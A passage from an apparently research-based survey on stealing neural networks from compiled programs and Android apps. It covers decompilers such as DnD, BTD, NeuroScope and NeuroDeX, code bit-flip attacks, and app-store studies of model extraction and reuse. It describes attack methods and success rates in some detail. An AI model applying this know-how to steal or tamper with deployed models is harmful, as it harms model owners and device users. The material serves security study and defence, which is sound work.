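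DnD also uses the formula to find the weights. It replaces *u* and *v* in *weight*(*u*, *v*) with every possible pair of values, calculates the four addresses, and reads the numbers stored there.

BTD obtains its formulas from a recording of the running program. A full recording of one convolution can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so BTD records only one pass of the outermost loop. It then works backwards from an output and discards every instruction that did not contribute to that output. For convolutions in Glow programs, this reduced the recording from 12.5 million instructions to about 104,000 on average. Executing the remaining instructions symbolically gives a formula in terms of memory addresses.

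In the small convolution, the first output depends on inputs 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from the start of the picture. Each number takes four bytes, so these are the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers, *a*, *b*, *d* and *e*. The output uses two neighbouring numbers from each row, so the grid is two wide. The second row starts at the fourth number, so the picture is three wide. If the previous operator's output was only one number wide, the program must have added one column of padding on each side.

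The amount of memory reserved for weights shows how many grids there are. If it is 64 bytes, it holds 16 weights, or four grids of four weights each. BTD can then find the step length *S* from the relation

*output width* = (*input width* + 2*P* − *K*)/*S* + 1

where *P* is the padding and *K* the width of the grid, and where any fraction in the division is dropped.

Weights are harder to recover when the compiler has rearranged them so that the chip can load several at once, because a decompiler that reads them in the usual order assigns the values to the wrong positions. BTD works out the new order from the spacing of the addresses in the formula. It succeeded for 33 of the 34 convolutions that TVM had optimised in this way.

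Programs from some other compilers, such as NNFusion and XLA, are easier to decompile because they call routines from a mathematical library, and the attacker can often identify an operator by the routine it calls. BTD intercepts these calls and reads from them the dimensions and the location of the parameters.

### How well the rebuilt networks worked

Wu and colleagues tested DnD on three image classifiers. They compiled each with Glow for three instruction sets (the machine languages of different processors) and with TVM for two of those sets, which gave 15 programs. DnD recovered the original architecture every time. They then recompiled the recovered networks and ran them on 10,000 test images. Each network gave every image the same label as the original had.

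Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 programs compiled with eight versions of three compilers. Most of the programs contained image classifiers, including VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. Decompiling all 65 took 60 hours. Training BTD's classifier took less than an hour, and finding the connections took only seconds per program. Recording the larger operators and discarding irrelevant instructions took much longer.

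BTD recovered 59 of the 65 programs correctly. All six failures involved ResNet18 compiled with TVM. In the three programs compiled without optimisation, BTD miscalculated the dimensions of a convolution and arrived at 8.44 output channels. One of its rules rejects dimensions that are not whole numbers, so it could detect and correct this error automatically.

In the three optimised programs, it put the weights of one convolution in the wrong order and did not detect the error. This affected about 73,000 of 11.7 million parameters, or 0.6 per cent, but the rebuilt network no longer behaved like the original. Liu and colleagues corrected the weights using the original model, which a real attacker would not have.

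To check the other networks, Liu and colleagues recompiled them with the same compiler and settings. They compared labels and confidence scores on 100 images, or on 50 inputs for the one text classifier. The recompiled programs matched the originals apart from tiny rounding differences, with no noticeable change in size or speed. This test used far fewer inputs than DnD's, but it could also detect errors too small to change a label. The researchers also moved recovered networks from ordinary processors to graphics processors by compiling them with different options, which a thief might do to reuse a network in another product.

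LibSteal cannot produce a working copy on its own because it recovers no weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each recovered architecture from scratch, with the same training settings as the original:

| Network | Layers, original | Layers, recovered | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11 | 10 | 99.17% | 99.04% |
| VGG16 | 60 | 38 | 93.16% | 90.59% |
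| ResNet20 | 72 | 49 | 91.65% | 83.92% |
| MobileNet | 91 | 66 | 83.16% | 75.00% |

The layer missing from the digit network is a dropout layer, which has an effect only during training, so LibSteal recovered every layer the program used. In the other networks, it also left out repeated layers. The copies are accurate because Zhang and colleagues trained them on public pictures. A thief would need comparable data, and private data is often the most valuable thing a company has put into its network.

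These experiments provide little evidence about language models. Liu and colleagues tried to compile two common text networks, but most of the compiler versions crashed or produced programs that gave wrong results. BTD correctly decompiled the few working programs. The largest network tested with DnD, BTD or LibSteal was a version of VGG16, which is small compared with current language models.

### Using the recovered network in further attacks

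In DnD's test on a microcontroller board, described at the start, a white-box attack did far more damage than a black-box attack that changed the images by the same amount. Liu and colleagues found that in 20 minutes, a white-box attack on a recovered ResNet18 produced 34,780 adversarial examples, while a black-box attack on the compiled program produced 228.

White-box attacks are faster because they can use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer. An attacker with only the program has to find this out by trying changes. But this experiment probably exaggerates the speed advantage, because the recovered network could run on a graphics processor while the original program ran on an ordinary processor. The attacks were also allowed changes ten times as large as those in the DnD experiment.

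The victim was ResNet18 compiled by TVM with full optimisation, the combination that BTD could not recover correctly without the original model. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they used the corrected network in this attack. If they did, they had help that a real attacker would lack. Otherwise, the result suggests that even a faulty copy can be good enough for making adversarial examples.

They also used the recovered network to generate pictures with DeepInversion, a method that starts from a random image and adjusts it until the network responds as it would to a real one. The method produced only noise when the researchers used the compiled program, but the recovered network gave good pictures. An attacker without training data could use such pictures to train another network.

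### What each tool needs

| Tool | What the attacker must have | Does the program have to run? | Compilers and processors tested | What the tool recovers from the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNReverse | Code library, graph file and parameter file | No | TVM; Intel and ARM | Operator types |
| LibSteal | Code library | No | TVM | Part of the architecture, no weights |
| DnD | Complete program | No | TVM and Glow; Intel-type (x86) and ARM | Architecture and parameters |
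| BTD | Complete program and one valid input | Yes | TVM, Glow and NNFusion; x86 only | Architecture and parameters |

"Binary access" therefore covers different situations. Zhang and colleagues defend their narrow assumption by noting that the separate graph file is specific to TVM, whose developers plan to remove it. But a network cannot run without its weights, so an attacker who has a working product will usually have them in some form. It is more plausible that an attacker has only the library if the maker encrypts the weights or delivers them separately. Zhang and colleagues write that they could recover the exact network if they had the other files.

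BTD requires the most control over the program, because the attacker has to run it and record what it does. It also requires knowing which compiler produced the program and whether optimisation was on, but BTD can determine both from the code, and did so without error. DnD can analyse the program without running it.

DnD and BTD do not handle code for graphics processors or specialised accelerators, because manufacturers publish too little about these chips' instructions. DnD also leaves out interpreter-based programs, whose model files already describe the network. None of the four tools supports quantised networks, which later decompilers such as *NeuroDeX* address. All four work on compiled code that has not been obfuscated.

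BTD would be no use against the imaginary door lock, whose microcontroller is unlikely to be an x86 processor. DnD might work if the maker had compiled the network with TVM or Glow, had not quantised it, and had left the program unencrypted. Wu and colleagues tested a similar case, using an NXP microcontroller and NXP's own version of Glow. However, they compiled and installed the network themselves, so they did not have to overcome any protection that a manufacturer might add to a finished product.

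## Experiments on harder binaries: quantised models, closed compilers and language-model tools

The first neural network decompilers worked only on code in a form they were built to recognise. DnD compared formulas with templates made from one compiler's output, and BTD's classifier was trained on the instructions that particular compiler versions produce. Many products contain code in other forms, and the imaginary door lock may well be one of them. Two tools from 2025, NeuroScope and NeuroDeX, can handle some of this code because they observe the program while it runs.

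### Where code patterns fail

An interpreter-based program uses the same general routine for every convolution in the network. Correctly labelling every function therefore reveals which operators the software supports, but not which ones this network uses or in what order. That information is in the model file, which some chip makers store in a proprietary format.

Closed compilers cause a similar problem. Chip makers usually supply their own development kits and update them often, so patterns learned from one version may not fit the next. *NeuroDeX* reports a retest in which BTD's classifier, even when trained separately for each version, labelled only 55 to 80 per cent of functions correctly on average, depending on the compiler and its settings.

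Heavy optimisation multiplies the patterns, because each combination of merged operators produces different code.

Unfamiliar processors are a further obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that decompiling programs for chips other than x86 requires having reverse-engineering tools that support those chips, and that some platforms don't use standalone programs. If a device has an accelerator, the main processor may send it a whole group of operators at once, so an observer sees only the group's input and output.

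A quantised network stores its weights as integers, which must be multiplied by a scale to recover the weights' values. If a weight is 0.75 and the compiler uses a scale of 1/128, the program contains the integer 96. The scale appears elsewhere in the program, often merged with other multiplications. An example in *NeuroDeX* multiplies by 1,868,940,544 and then shifts the result right by 40 bits, which is equivalent to multiplying by about 0.0017. A decompiler that expects ordinary decimal weights would recover the network's connections correctly, but the weights it recovered would be unusable.

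### Recognising operators from their data

If a function receives −2, 3, −1 and 4 and returns 0, 3, 0 and 4, it is probably a ReLU, whatever its code looks like. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) built *NeuroScope* on this idea. An operator's code varies with the compiler and chip, but the relation between its input and output stays the same.

The data in memory is harder to interpret than in this example because it is a flat list of numbers. Eight numbers could be a 4 × 2 table or a 2 × 2 × 2 block, and the attacker doesn't know the weights or settings either. Trying every possibility would take too long, so Wu and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise the operators.

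They generated 100,000 artificial pairs of inputs and outputs for each of 12 operators, using random dimensions, settings and weights. One network was trained to identify the operator, and each of the others to estimate a single setting, such as the size of a convolution's grid. The networks also received simple statistics, such as the number of zeros in the output, which is much higher for a convolution followed by a ReLU than for a convolution alone. With these statistics, the first network correctly identified 98.1 per cent of the operators in artificial test data, compared with 88.7 per cent without them. This training happens once and does not depend on the victim's compiler.

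To analyse a particular device, NeuroScope goes through four steps:

1. It makes the program run on the ordinary processor instead of the accelerator. Many programs include code for both, so that they still work if the accelerator is missing.
2. It looks for functions with deeply nested loops and instructions that process several numbers at once. A debugger then shows which of these functions the program actually uses.
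3. It records the memory addresses that each function reads and writes. The largest group of addresses read is usually the input, and the largest group written is the output.
4. It runs the program on ten different inputs and copies the data each time. The trained networks identify each operator and its settings by majority vote. As in DnD, matching addresses show which operators are connected.

Wu and colleagues tested NeuroScope on an NXP board with no accelerator and a Texas Instruments board with one. They installed a digit classifier and ResNet-18 on both boards, and two small networks for sequences on the Texas Instruments board only. They made 100 attempts on each of the six combinations of network and board, using ten inputs per attempt. NeuroScope recovered the exact architecture every time for four combinations. It recovered ResNet-18 correctly in 99 attempts on the Texas Instruments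 board and 92 on the NXP board. In every failed attempt, it confused average pooling with max pooling, which give the same result when all the numbers in a block are equal.

The 92 per cent figure is how often ten inputs were enough for one particular program, not the share of networks that NeuroScope can recover. The artificial training data also covered only common settings, such as convolution grids up to seven wide and steps of one or two, so the tests provide little evidence about unusual designs.

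### A network from a closed development kit

Wu and colleagues also analysed an image classifier that they had not compiled themselves. It came with DeepViewRT, a closed-source development kit for another NXP board, and they had no original model to compare with their result. NeuroScope found 58 operators, mostly alternating convolutions and ReLUs, and the team identified the network as MobileNet v2, a common design for phones.

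That identification is uncertain. MobileNet v2 normally contains shortcuts whose results the network adds together, but the published description of the recovered network includes none. The copy of MobileNet v2 in NeuroDeX's test set has 104 operators. Merged operators could explain some of the difference, but nobody can tell whether NeuroScope made mistakes without the original model.

The researchers then tested whether knowing the design helped them fool the classifier. They took a public, pretrained MobileNet v2, adjusted it to match the victim's outputs on 1,000 images, and computed adversarial examples on it. For comparison, they did the same with a public ResNet-50, as an attacker who didn't know the design might. The victim classified 74.4 per cent of the unaltered images correctly.

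| Maximum change to the image | Victim's accuracy, examples from MobileNet v2 | Victim's accuracy, examples from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% | 49.9% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 35.6% |

The closer design helped, although much less for the smallest changes. But an attacker could have got the same benefit without analysing the program, by guessing that a small device would use MobileNet v2. The experiment also relied on a public network trained on the same 1,000 categories as the victim. For a company's private categories, the attacker would have to find suitable training images.

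NeuroScope does not recover weights. Wu and colleagues suggest finding them in memory and trying different arrangements until the operator's calculated output matches the recorded one, but they have not built this.

The tool also requires enough control over the device to run the program and attach a debugger. It fails if the maker has disabled debugging and the attacker finds no other way to observe the program. It also fails if the software cannot run without its accelerator. Wu and colleagues give Nvidia's TensorRT on Jetson computers as an example, the same kind of system that BarraCUDA attacked with a probe. They did not test heavily optimised or obfuscated programs.

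### Adding a language model to a decompiler

NeuroDeX recovers weights as well as architecture, and handles heavy optimisation and some quantised networks. Unlike NeuroScope, it works only on networks compiled ahead of time. It uses a language model for parts of the work and ordinary program analysis for the rest.

NeuroDeX first runs Ghidra, a general decompiler, to turn each function into C-like code. Like LibSteal, it also reads the dimensions of each function's inputs and outputs from the checks that TVM inserts into compiled programs. These dimensions often identify the operator or leave only a few candidates. The language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) then uses the decompiled code to choose among the candidates. Glow's code contains no such checks, so the model has to choose from the full list of operators.

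NeuroDeX identifies merged operators by running the program and tracking the data. For example, if a convolution's function reads an extra set of numbers and multiplies by them, it contains a merged multiplication.

NeuroDeX finds many settings by calculation. For max pooling, it records one input and output, then tries different grid sizes, steps and paddings until the simulated result matches the recorded output. For average pooling, its language model infers the grid size from a constant in the code. A 7 × 7 grid has 49 positions, so the function multiplies by 1/49, or about 0.0204. In one case the code multiplied by 0.00591716, which is 1/169 and indicates a 13 × 13 grid, but the language model answered 17. A person can easily find and correct this error.

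Finally, NeuroDeX connects the operators by their memory addresses, copies the weights and puts them in the usual order. Unlike DnD, it has to run the program, but if the network is not quantised, a meaningless input in the right format is enough.

The tests covered 96 programs made from 12 networks, mostly image classifiers. Of the programs, 88 were not quantised, and ten of those were for 64-bit ARM processors. NeuroDeX identified 99.2 per cent of the operators in TVM programs and 97.6 per cent in Glow programs. It then rebuilt networks that agreed with the originals on up to 500 test inputs, apart from small differences in confidence scores. The exception was the Inception v1 network compiled with Glow, where the copy gave the same label as the program for 96.4 per cent of inputs. The developers attribute the mismatches to precision lost during compilation.

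This agreement was reached after errors in naming operators were corrected. About half of those errors had no fixed pattern, and the researchers corrected them by reading the decompiled code. The others either followed patterns that NeuroDeX could detect or showed up when it compared intermediate results with those of the running program. A real attacker can make the same corrections without the original model, but needs someone who understands both compiled code and neural networks.

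NeuroDeX also recovered ResNet18 from optimised TVM programs, where BTD had put some weights in the wrong order. NeuroDeX identified the operators and settings of an optimised ResNet18 in about two minutes, compared with eleven for BTD. For a Glow version, NeuroDeX took two minutes and BTD took forty.

The choice of language model matters more than the developers suggest. In a comparison on three networks, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 identified at least 93 per cent of the operators in every program. The smaller GPT-4o mini did well on unoptimised TVM code but identified only 31 to 37 per cent of the operators in Glow code.

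### Recovering quantised weights

The remaining eight programs contained four quantised image classifiers, each compiled in two ways. The first way uses a single scale for all operators. In the second, the compiler uses sample data to choose a separate scale for each operator, which makes the quantised network more precise.

NeuroDeX can calculate weights close to the original ones from the stored integers and the multiplications in the code if the scale is shared. With separate scales, it often can't identify which multiplications belong to the quantisation. If a layer stores the integers 2, −4 and 6, for example, the real weights are 2*s*, −4*s* and 6*s*, where *s* is unknown, so the attacker has to find one number for the layer instead of three. In a real network, one such number can apply to thousands of weights.

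NeuroDeX finds these multipliers by training. It runs 5,000 images through the program, collects the answers, and adjusts only the multipliers until the copy gives similar answers. Remote attacks also train a copy on the victim's answers, but here the binary has already supplied nearly everything the copy would otherwise have to learn. When the researchers instead trained all the weights of the same architectures on the same 5,000 images, no copy agreed with its victim on more than 0.6 per cent of test images.

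With separate scales, every recovered copy gave the same label as the program for at least 73.0 per cent of test images. With a shared scale, the average over all eight copies was 72 per cent and the lowest result was 26.4 per cent. The two networks designed for phones, MnasNet and MobileNet v2, had the lowest shared-scale results. The developers explain that these networks have fewer parameters and are more sensitive to errors in the scale.

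These copies agree with the originals much more often than random guessing among 1,000 categories would, but they are not functionally equivalent. A rival company could perhaps use the better ones as a starting point for further training. A copy that disagrees with the lock on a quarter of faces would be less useful to a burglar who wants to exploit the lock's mistakes, although adversarial examples sometimes work even on networks that differ this much. NeuroDeX's tests did not include such attacks, and none of its test programs ran on a microcontroller like the lock's.

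### Language-model agents on ordinary programs

In NeuroDeX, the language model answers narrow questions about one function at a time. An agent is a language model with a broader task, which uses disassemblers, debuggers and other tools and chooses each step based on earlier results. If agents could analyse compiled networks on their own, an attacker would need much less expertise.

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, in which an agent has to find a secret piece of text by working out how a program behaves. On hard puzzles, agents usually recovered the program's structure but failed to understand its logic, such as the conditions a valid input must meet. A larger budget or more reasoning effort fixed few of these failures, and newer or more expensive models were not reliably better. Some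 successes may be due to memory, because the models could reproduce answers to puzzles from one public collection after reading only the descriptions.

In *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, using 45,000 samples to test tools that turn compiled code back into source code with language models. The tools did worse on the compact instruction set of small ARM devices than on the instruction sets of ordinary computers, and worse still when the compiler had optimised the code heavily. They also had trouble with languages other than C. Typically, the danger is that the recovered code looks flawless but behaves slightly differently from the original program. In a neural network, one wrong loop index could assign every weight in a layer to the wrong place.

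*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, by Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), reviews further limits. In one study it cites, two common forms of obfuscation each reduced the success of language-model decompilation by more than 70 per cent. Large programs do not fit into a model's working context, so an agent has to analyse them in pieces and may miss connections between the pieces. The review also gives a rough idea of how much processing such analysis requires. Another group used five language models to look for malicious changes in 104 programs. Each model processed between 100 and 500 million tokens, or about one to five million per program, even after the researchers had removed the unchanged parts.

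Neither Benkraouda and colleagues nor Kohli and colleagues tested neural network binaries, so their results cannot show how well an agent would recover a network. Compiled networks might be easier in some respects, because they consist of a limited set of operators and an attacker can check each one against the running program. But they are much less tolerant of small numerical errors than a puzzle with a short secret answer. An agent could also use a specialised tool such as NeuroDeX instead of reading all the code itself.

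### Using the program's structure to damage it

Knowledge of a compiled network can help an attacker tamper with it as well as copy it. The Rowhammer attacks described earlier read or changed a network's weights by disturbing memory. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues changed the machine code instead.

A single bit in an instruction can determine which operation the processor performs, which address it reads or how often a loop runs. For example, if a loop processes 64 channels and the code stores this limit in binary as 1000000, flipping the 1 makes the limit zero, and the loop may skip nearly all its work. Every later operator then receives wrong data, whatever the weights are.

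Because of this, the attacker doesn't have to know the weights, and Chen and colleagues assume one who knows only the network's architecture. The attacker builds several networks with that architecture and different weights, compiles them, and searches their code for bits that ruin all of them. The same bits will probably ruin the victim. About 70 per cent of the bits chosen this way worked, compared with 2 per cent for a baseline search. These networks have to contain the same machine code as the victim, so the attacker presumably also needs the right compiler and settings.

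The researchers tested 16 programs compiled with TVM and Glow from three large networks, and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per program. In attacks on real DDR4 memory, reducing a classifier to random guessing took 1.4 bit flips on average. A single flip was enough in 71.1 per cent of the attacks, and three or fewer in 95.6 per cent. Quantised programs were just as easy to ruin, although attacks on quantised weights had needed up to 23 times as many flips as attacks on unquantised ones. Defences that check or protect only the weights do not detect changes to the code.

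This co-located attacker runs an ordinary program on the victim's machine and sends harmless queries to the network during the attack. The machine's memory must be susceptible to Rowhammer, but the attacker does not need permission to read the victim's files. Chen and colleagues say that no existing attack fully recovers a network's weights. That seems to conflict with the results of DnD and BTD, but those tools need a program that the attacker can read, which this attacker does not have.

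Binary access would make the preparation easier. A decompiler could supply the architecture, and an attacker with an exact copy of the program could test the effect of flipping each bit on that copy. But the attacker would still have to run software on the victim's machine to flip a bit in its memory. This is plausible on a rented server that several customers share. On the door lock, which runs only its maker's software, an attacker would first have to break in some other way, and could then probably change the program without Rowhammer.

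### Untested targets

None of these tools decompiles a network from code that runs on a specialised accelerator. NeuroScope avoids the accelerator, and NeuroDeX targets ordinary processors. Kohli and colleagues list one method, PtxDec, that translates intermediate code for Nvidia GPUs back into source code. PtxDec was tested on code that TVM had optimised. It recovers source code for individual GPU functions, but not a complete network with its connections and weights.

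The experiments also omit large language models. NeuroScope does not support transformer blocks, the main components of these models, although Wu and colleagues estimate that adding a new operator would take one or two days of work. *NeuroDeX* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that its developers know of no mature way to compile a language model into a single standalone program for a device. Existing software usually optimises the calculations but stores the weights in separate files. In that case, an attacker would start with those files and need a decompiler only if their format or the model's architecture was unknown.

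## Measurements of shipped products: how often a model can be taken from an app or device

Researchers tested the decompilers mostly on networks they had compiled themselves. Other studies examine products that anyone can download, nearly all of them Android apps, and count how many contain a model that an outsider could take.

"Taking" a model can mean obtaining its file, reading the architecture and parameters in it, or using the model. An attacker may be able to do one of these without the others. For example, an encrypted file is as easy to copy as any other, but the attacker can't read the model in it without decrypting it. An attacker can also sometimes use a model without being able to read it.

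### Looking inside app packages

An Android app comes as a compressed package, which anyone can download and unpack. For *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in all, in June 2018 and again in September. Their tool searched each app's libraries for text typical of neural networks or of 16 frameworks, the general-purpose software that runs model files. In the September sample it found 211 apps that used deep learning, which made up 1.3 per cent of the apps but 11.9 per cent of the downloads.

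The researchers extracted 176 models from 71 of those apps. They suggest that the other apps either hid their models well or downloaded them after installation. Nayan and colleagues report 211 extracted models, but 211 is the number of apps.

Xu and colleagues could determine how well 120 models were protected. Of these, 23 were encrypted or stored in a format that the framework could not read. Another 24 had lost only descriptive text, such as layer names, which left their operators and weights in place. The remaining 73 had no protection. A thief could have read the weights of 97 of the 120 models, or 81 per cent. This figure excludes the best-hidden models, which the researchers never found.

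*Mind Your Weight(s)* covered 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and found 1,468 that contained models. Its tool, ModelXRay, searches app packages for framework libraries and likely model files, then uses entropy to check whether a file is encrypted. Entropy measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values, from 0 if every byte is the same to 8 if all values occur equally often, as they nearly do in encrypted data. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. ModelXRay classifies a file as encrypted if it scores above 7.99, after ruling out ordinary compressed files.

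By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41 per cent) did not protect their models. This overall figure mostly reflects 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store that supplied 1,131 of the apps, where the share was 34 per cent. On Google Play, it was 74 per cent. The difference may be partly due to the suppliers that developers use. More than 79 per cent of apps built on the framework of SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition models, had encrypted models, compared with around 20 per cent of apps using TensorFlow.

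Two other percentages in the paper do not match its counts. It reports that 77 per cent of individual models were unprotected, but 4,254 of 6,522 is 65 per cent. It also gives ModelXRay's rate of missed apps as 6.8 per cent, but the tool missed 30 of the 219 apps known to contain models, which is 14 per cent. The lower figure comes from dividing by a total that also includes 219 apps without models.

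Searching for text can also produce false alarms. In a retest reported with a later tool, DeMistify, ModelXRay flagged the name "PatternNode" as a sign of a neural network because it contains the letters "rnn", the abbreviation for recurrent neural network.

"Unprotected" in this study means unencrypted. A model in a secret format counts as unprotected if its entropy is low enough, even though someone who copies it might not be able to read it. The 41 per cent is therefore better evidence of how often model files can be copied than of how often they can be read.

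### Taking models from memory

An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so ModelXtractor, the second tool in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, runs the app on the attacker's own phone and monitors memory for blocks large enough to hold a model. It normally copies such a block just before the app releases it, when the whole decrypted model is in memory.

The researchers tried this on 82 apps. They got the network to run in 29 of them and extracted models from 18. The paper reports this success rate as 66 per cent, although 18 of 29 is 62 per cent. The rate across all 82 apps was 22 per cent, but many of the failures had little to do with protection. For example, some loan and banking apps would not start the network until the user had registered with a local phone number or bank account, so an attacker living in the right country could have got further.

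The researchers chose the Chinese apps for the popularity and variety of their models, so neither percentage applies to encrypted apps in general. But popular models are attractive targets, because a thief who extracts one from a single app has the same model that the other apps use. The 18 extracted models appeared in 347 apps.

*Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combines both approaches. Its tool, AdvDroid, first looks for readable model files. If it finds none, it looks for the code that loads a model, then runs the app and copies the model from memory. Among 62,583 apps, 568 contained a total of 960 models, of which 245 were distinct. Of these 245, 177 were plain files for public frameworks and 60 were protected models that AdvDroid copied from memory. The other eight used private frameworks, and the researchers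 could not load them outside their apps.

The attacker could therefore read 237 of the 245 models, or 97 per cent. The total excludes any model that AdvDroid failed to find, so 97 per cent is not the tool's success rate.

A stolen model may also be partly public already. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, studied hundreds of Google Play apps and found that many of their models resembled one another and were adapted from public pre-trained models. A thief who takes an adapted model gains mainly the changes its developer made. The researchers attacked ten apps by finding a similar public model for each, and all ten attacks succeeded.

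### From a file to a working model

An attacker who can read a model file may still not know how to use the model. Deng and colleagues give the example of an app that recognises traffic lights. The model returns a number, and the app's code determines which number means green, red or yellow. The code also resizes and adjusts each picture before passing it to the model. Without this information, an attacker could run the model but would not know how to prepare its inputs or interpret its outputs.

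Existing methods for making adversarial examples worked directly on only 16 of the 245 models (6.5 per cent). When AdvDroid also worked out the inputs and labels from the app's code, the number rose to 116 (47 per cent). These figures count the models that the researchers could fool, which is harder than running a stolen model. According to *Mind Your Weight(s)*, more than 81 per cent of the apps it studied contained models that an attacker could use directly, because they take ordinary inputs such as images and run on common frameworks.

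One exception was a malware detector whose developer had encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model takes as input, but not the model itself. The researchers recovered the list by watching the app decrypt it.

Another obstacle is that phone frameworks generally compute a network's outputs but not the gradients that white-box attacks use. For the neuron 2·max(0, *x* − 1) from the earlier example, a phone framework would return 4 at *x* = 3 but has no function for computing the slope, which is 2.

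A tool called REOM converts model files for TensorFlow Lite, Google's phone framework, into a form that training software can load. The conversion keeps the weights the same and lets the training software calculate gradients through them. REOM's developers report that it converted 92.6 per cent of 244 files, or about 226. All of these files were already in a known format, so the result applies to attackers who have already obtained a model and can read it.

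### Using a model without reading it

In *DeMistify*, the largest of the app-store studies, Ren, Zuo and colleagues made apps run their own models on an attacker's inputs, rather than trying to read the models. They started with 427,471 of the most installed free apps on Google Play as of September 2021. Automatic searches found 2,207 that seemed to run networks on the phone, and the researchers kept 1,511 after checking these by hand.

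DeMistify works backwards from the libraries that run the network:

1. It finds the functions through which the rest of the app calls these libraries.
2. It traces the calls to the app's highest-level functions for that service, such as one that takes a photograph and returns the position of a face.
3. It works out the order in which the app calls these functions and the values it passes to them.
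4. It writes a script that starts the app, calls the functions with the attacker's picture and collects the answer.

The script uses the app's own code, so any licence check or model decryption happens as usual. In one finance app, for example, the function that prepares face recognition also loads and checks the licence. The attacker does not need to know the model's format and never learns its weights.

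The method worked for 1,250 of the 1,511 apps, or 83 per cent. The researchers counted an app as a success if the script returned the same results as the app, such as the same face position. The 1,511 exclude apps that crashed or showed no relevant service during the manual check, so the success rate would be lower across all the apps the automatic search found.

The format of the model made surprisingly little difference to whether an attacker could use it:

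| Models in the app | Apps | Reused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, in a known format | 401 | 68% |
| In a custom format | 1,025 | 92% |
| Encrypted | 85 | 45% |

Custom formats did not hinder DeMistify. Its success rate was higher for apps that used them, probably because of how their suppliers wrote the surrounding code. The rate was lowest for apps with encrypted models, but there were only 85 of them. Most of the 50 failures the researchers examined came from limits of the analysis tools or from mistakes in choosing functions and their inputs. Two apps failed because the researchers had no suitable input, an electrocardiogram for one and road conditions for the other.

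DeMistify lets an attacker query a model much as a customer of a cloud service would, except that nobody counts the queries. Ren and colleagues used this access to attack a smile detector supplied by Google. They ran pictures of faces through the app, trained a substitute model on its outputs and used the substitute to make adversarial examples. The share of these examples that also fooled the original was 11 per cent with 3,000 pictures and 42 per cent with 24,000. Reusing a model through its app is less useful to an attacker than having a readable file, because an attacker who can read the weights needs no substitute.

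### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Apps examined | Apps with networks | Unprotected | What counts as protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500 | 211 | 61% of 120 models | Encryption, unreadable format or removed names |
| *Mind Your Weight(s)* | 46,753 | 1,468 | 41% of apps | Encryption |
| Deng and colleagues | 62,583 | 568 | 72% of 245 distinct models | Encryption or a private framework |
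| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 | 1,511 | 61% of 15,435 models, 27% of apps | Encryption or custom format |

These figures cannot be read as a trend, because the studies used different stores and definitions, and some counted apps while others counted models. In DeMistify's sample, 61 per cent of models were plain files, but only 27 per cent of apps fell into the plain category. An app contained ten models on average, and DeMistify presumably put apps with a mixture of formats in the custom category.

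Only 2 per cent of the models in that sample were encrypted, while 37 per cent were in a custom format. An attacker could copy the custom-format files out of the package but would need to understand the format to read them. Analysing the program that reads the files would help. NeuroScope, the tool from the previous section that recognises operators from their data, could in principle recover the architecture by monitoring that program as it runs.

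### Networks compiled into code

The decompilers DnD, BTD and NeuroDeX are designed for networks compiled ahead of time. None of the four large app studies counts how many apps contain such networks. *Mind Your Weight(s)* mentions that some developers compile models into the app's code and remove function names, but gives no number. Xu and colleagues note that Xiaomi's framework MACE can turn a model into C++ code. At least 18 of the 1,468 apps in *Mind Your Weight(s)* used MACE, but this does not show how many used it to produce C++ code.

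The search methods would also tend to miss compiled networks, because they rely on finding model files, libraries from known frameworks, or characteristic text. A network compiled into machine code needs no separate model file, and the program may contain none of the expected text. However, Xu and colleagues searched for words such as "convolution" and found 34 apps that used none of the frameworks on their list. They concluded that these apps had their own software for running networks, which could be a private interpreter or compiled code.

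*Mind Your Weight(s)* found 109 apps that contained framework libraries but no model files, and inferred that they downloaded their models later. That is probably true of most, but some may have had a network compiled into their code, which ModelXRay could not have distinguished from a missing model.

More recent evidence also suggests that model files are the usual choice on phones. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents interpreter-based deployment as the normal arrangement and names the file formats of Google's LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), Apple's Core ML, and ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on devices. This describes common practice and is not a count of apps.

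The app studies provide no data on microcontrollers or servers. The reasons to compile a network are strongest on small devices, but that does not show how common compiled networks are there. On a server, the share of compiled networks matters less to an outsider, who normally has neither the program nor the model file.

Binary access is a realistic assumption for Android apps because anyone can get the package. Most attackers who do so will not need a neural network decompiler, because they will find a model file, often a readable one. The number of apps that would require a decompiler is still unknown.

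### iPhones, language models and locks

All four large studies examined Android apps. Hu and colleagues extended the work to iPhones in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023). They investigated why developers sometimes use different models in the iPhone and Android versions of the same app, and successfully attacked real iPhone apps through their models. A thief who finds a model well protected on one platform may still learn something from the app's version on the other, but the two versions may contain different models.

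The newest of the four Android samples dates from 2021, before language models became common on phones. The models in those samples were much smaller than language models, with a median size of 1.6 megabytes in the study by Xu and colleagues. Nayan and colleagues mention MLC Chat, an app that runs language models on Android phones, and Huang, Zheng and colleagues mention two versions of Google's Gemma 4 designed for mobile devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* adds language models that run inside a web browser. All of these language models need their weights on the user's device while they run.

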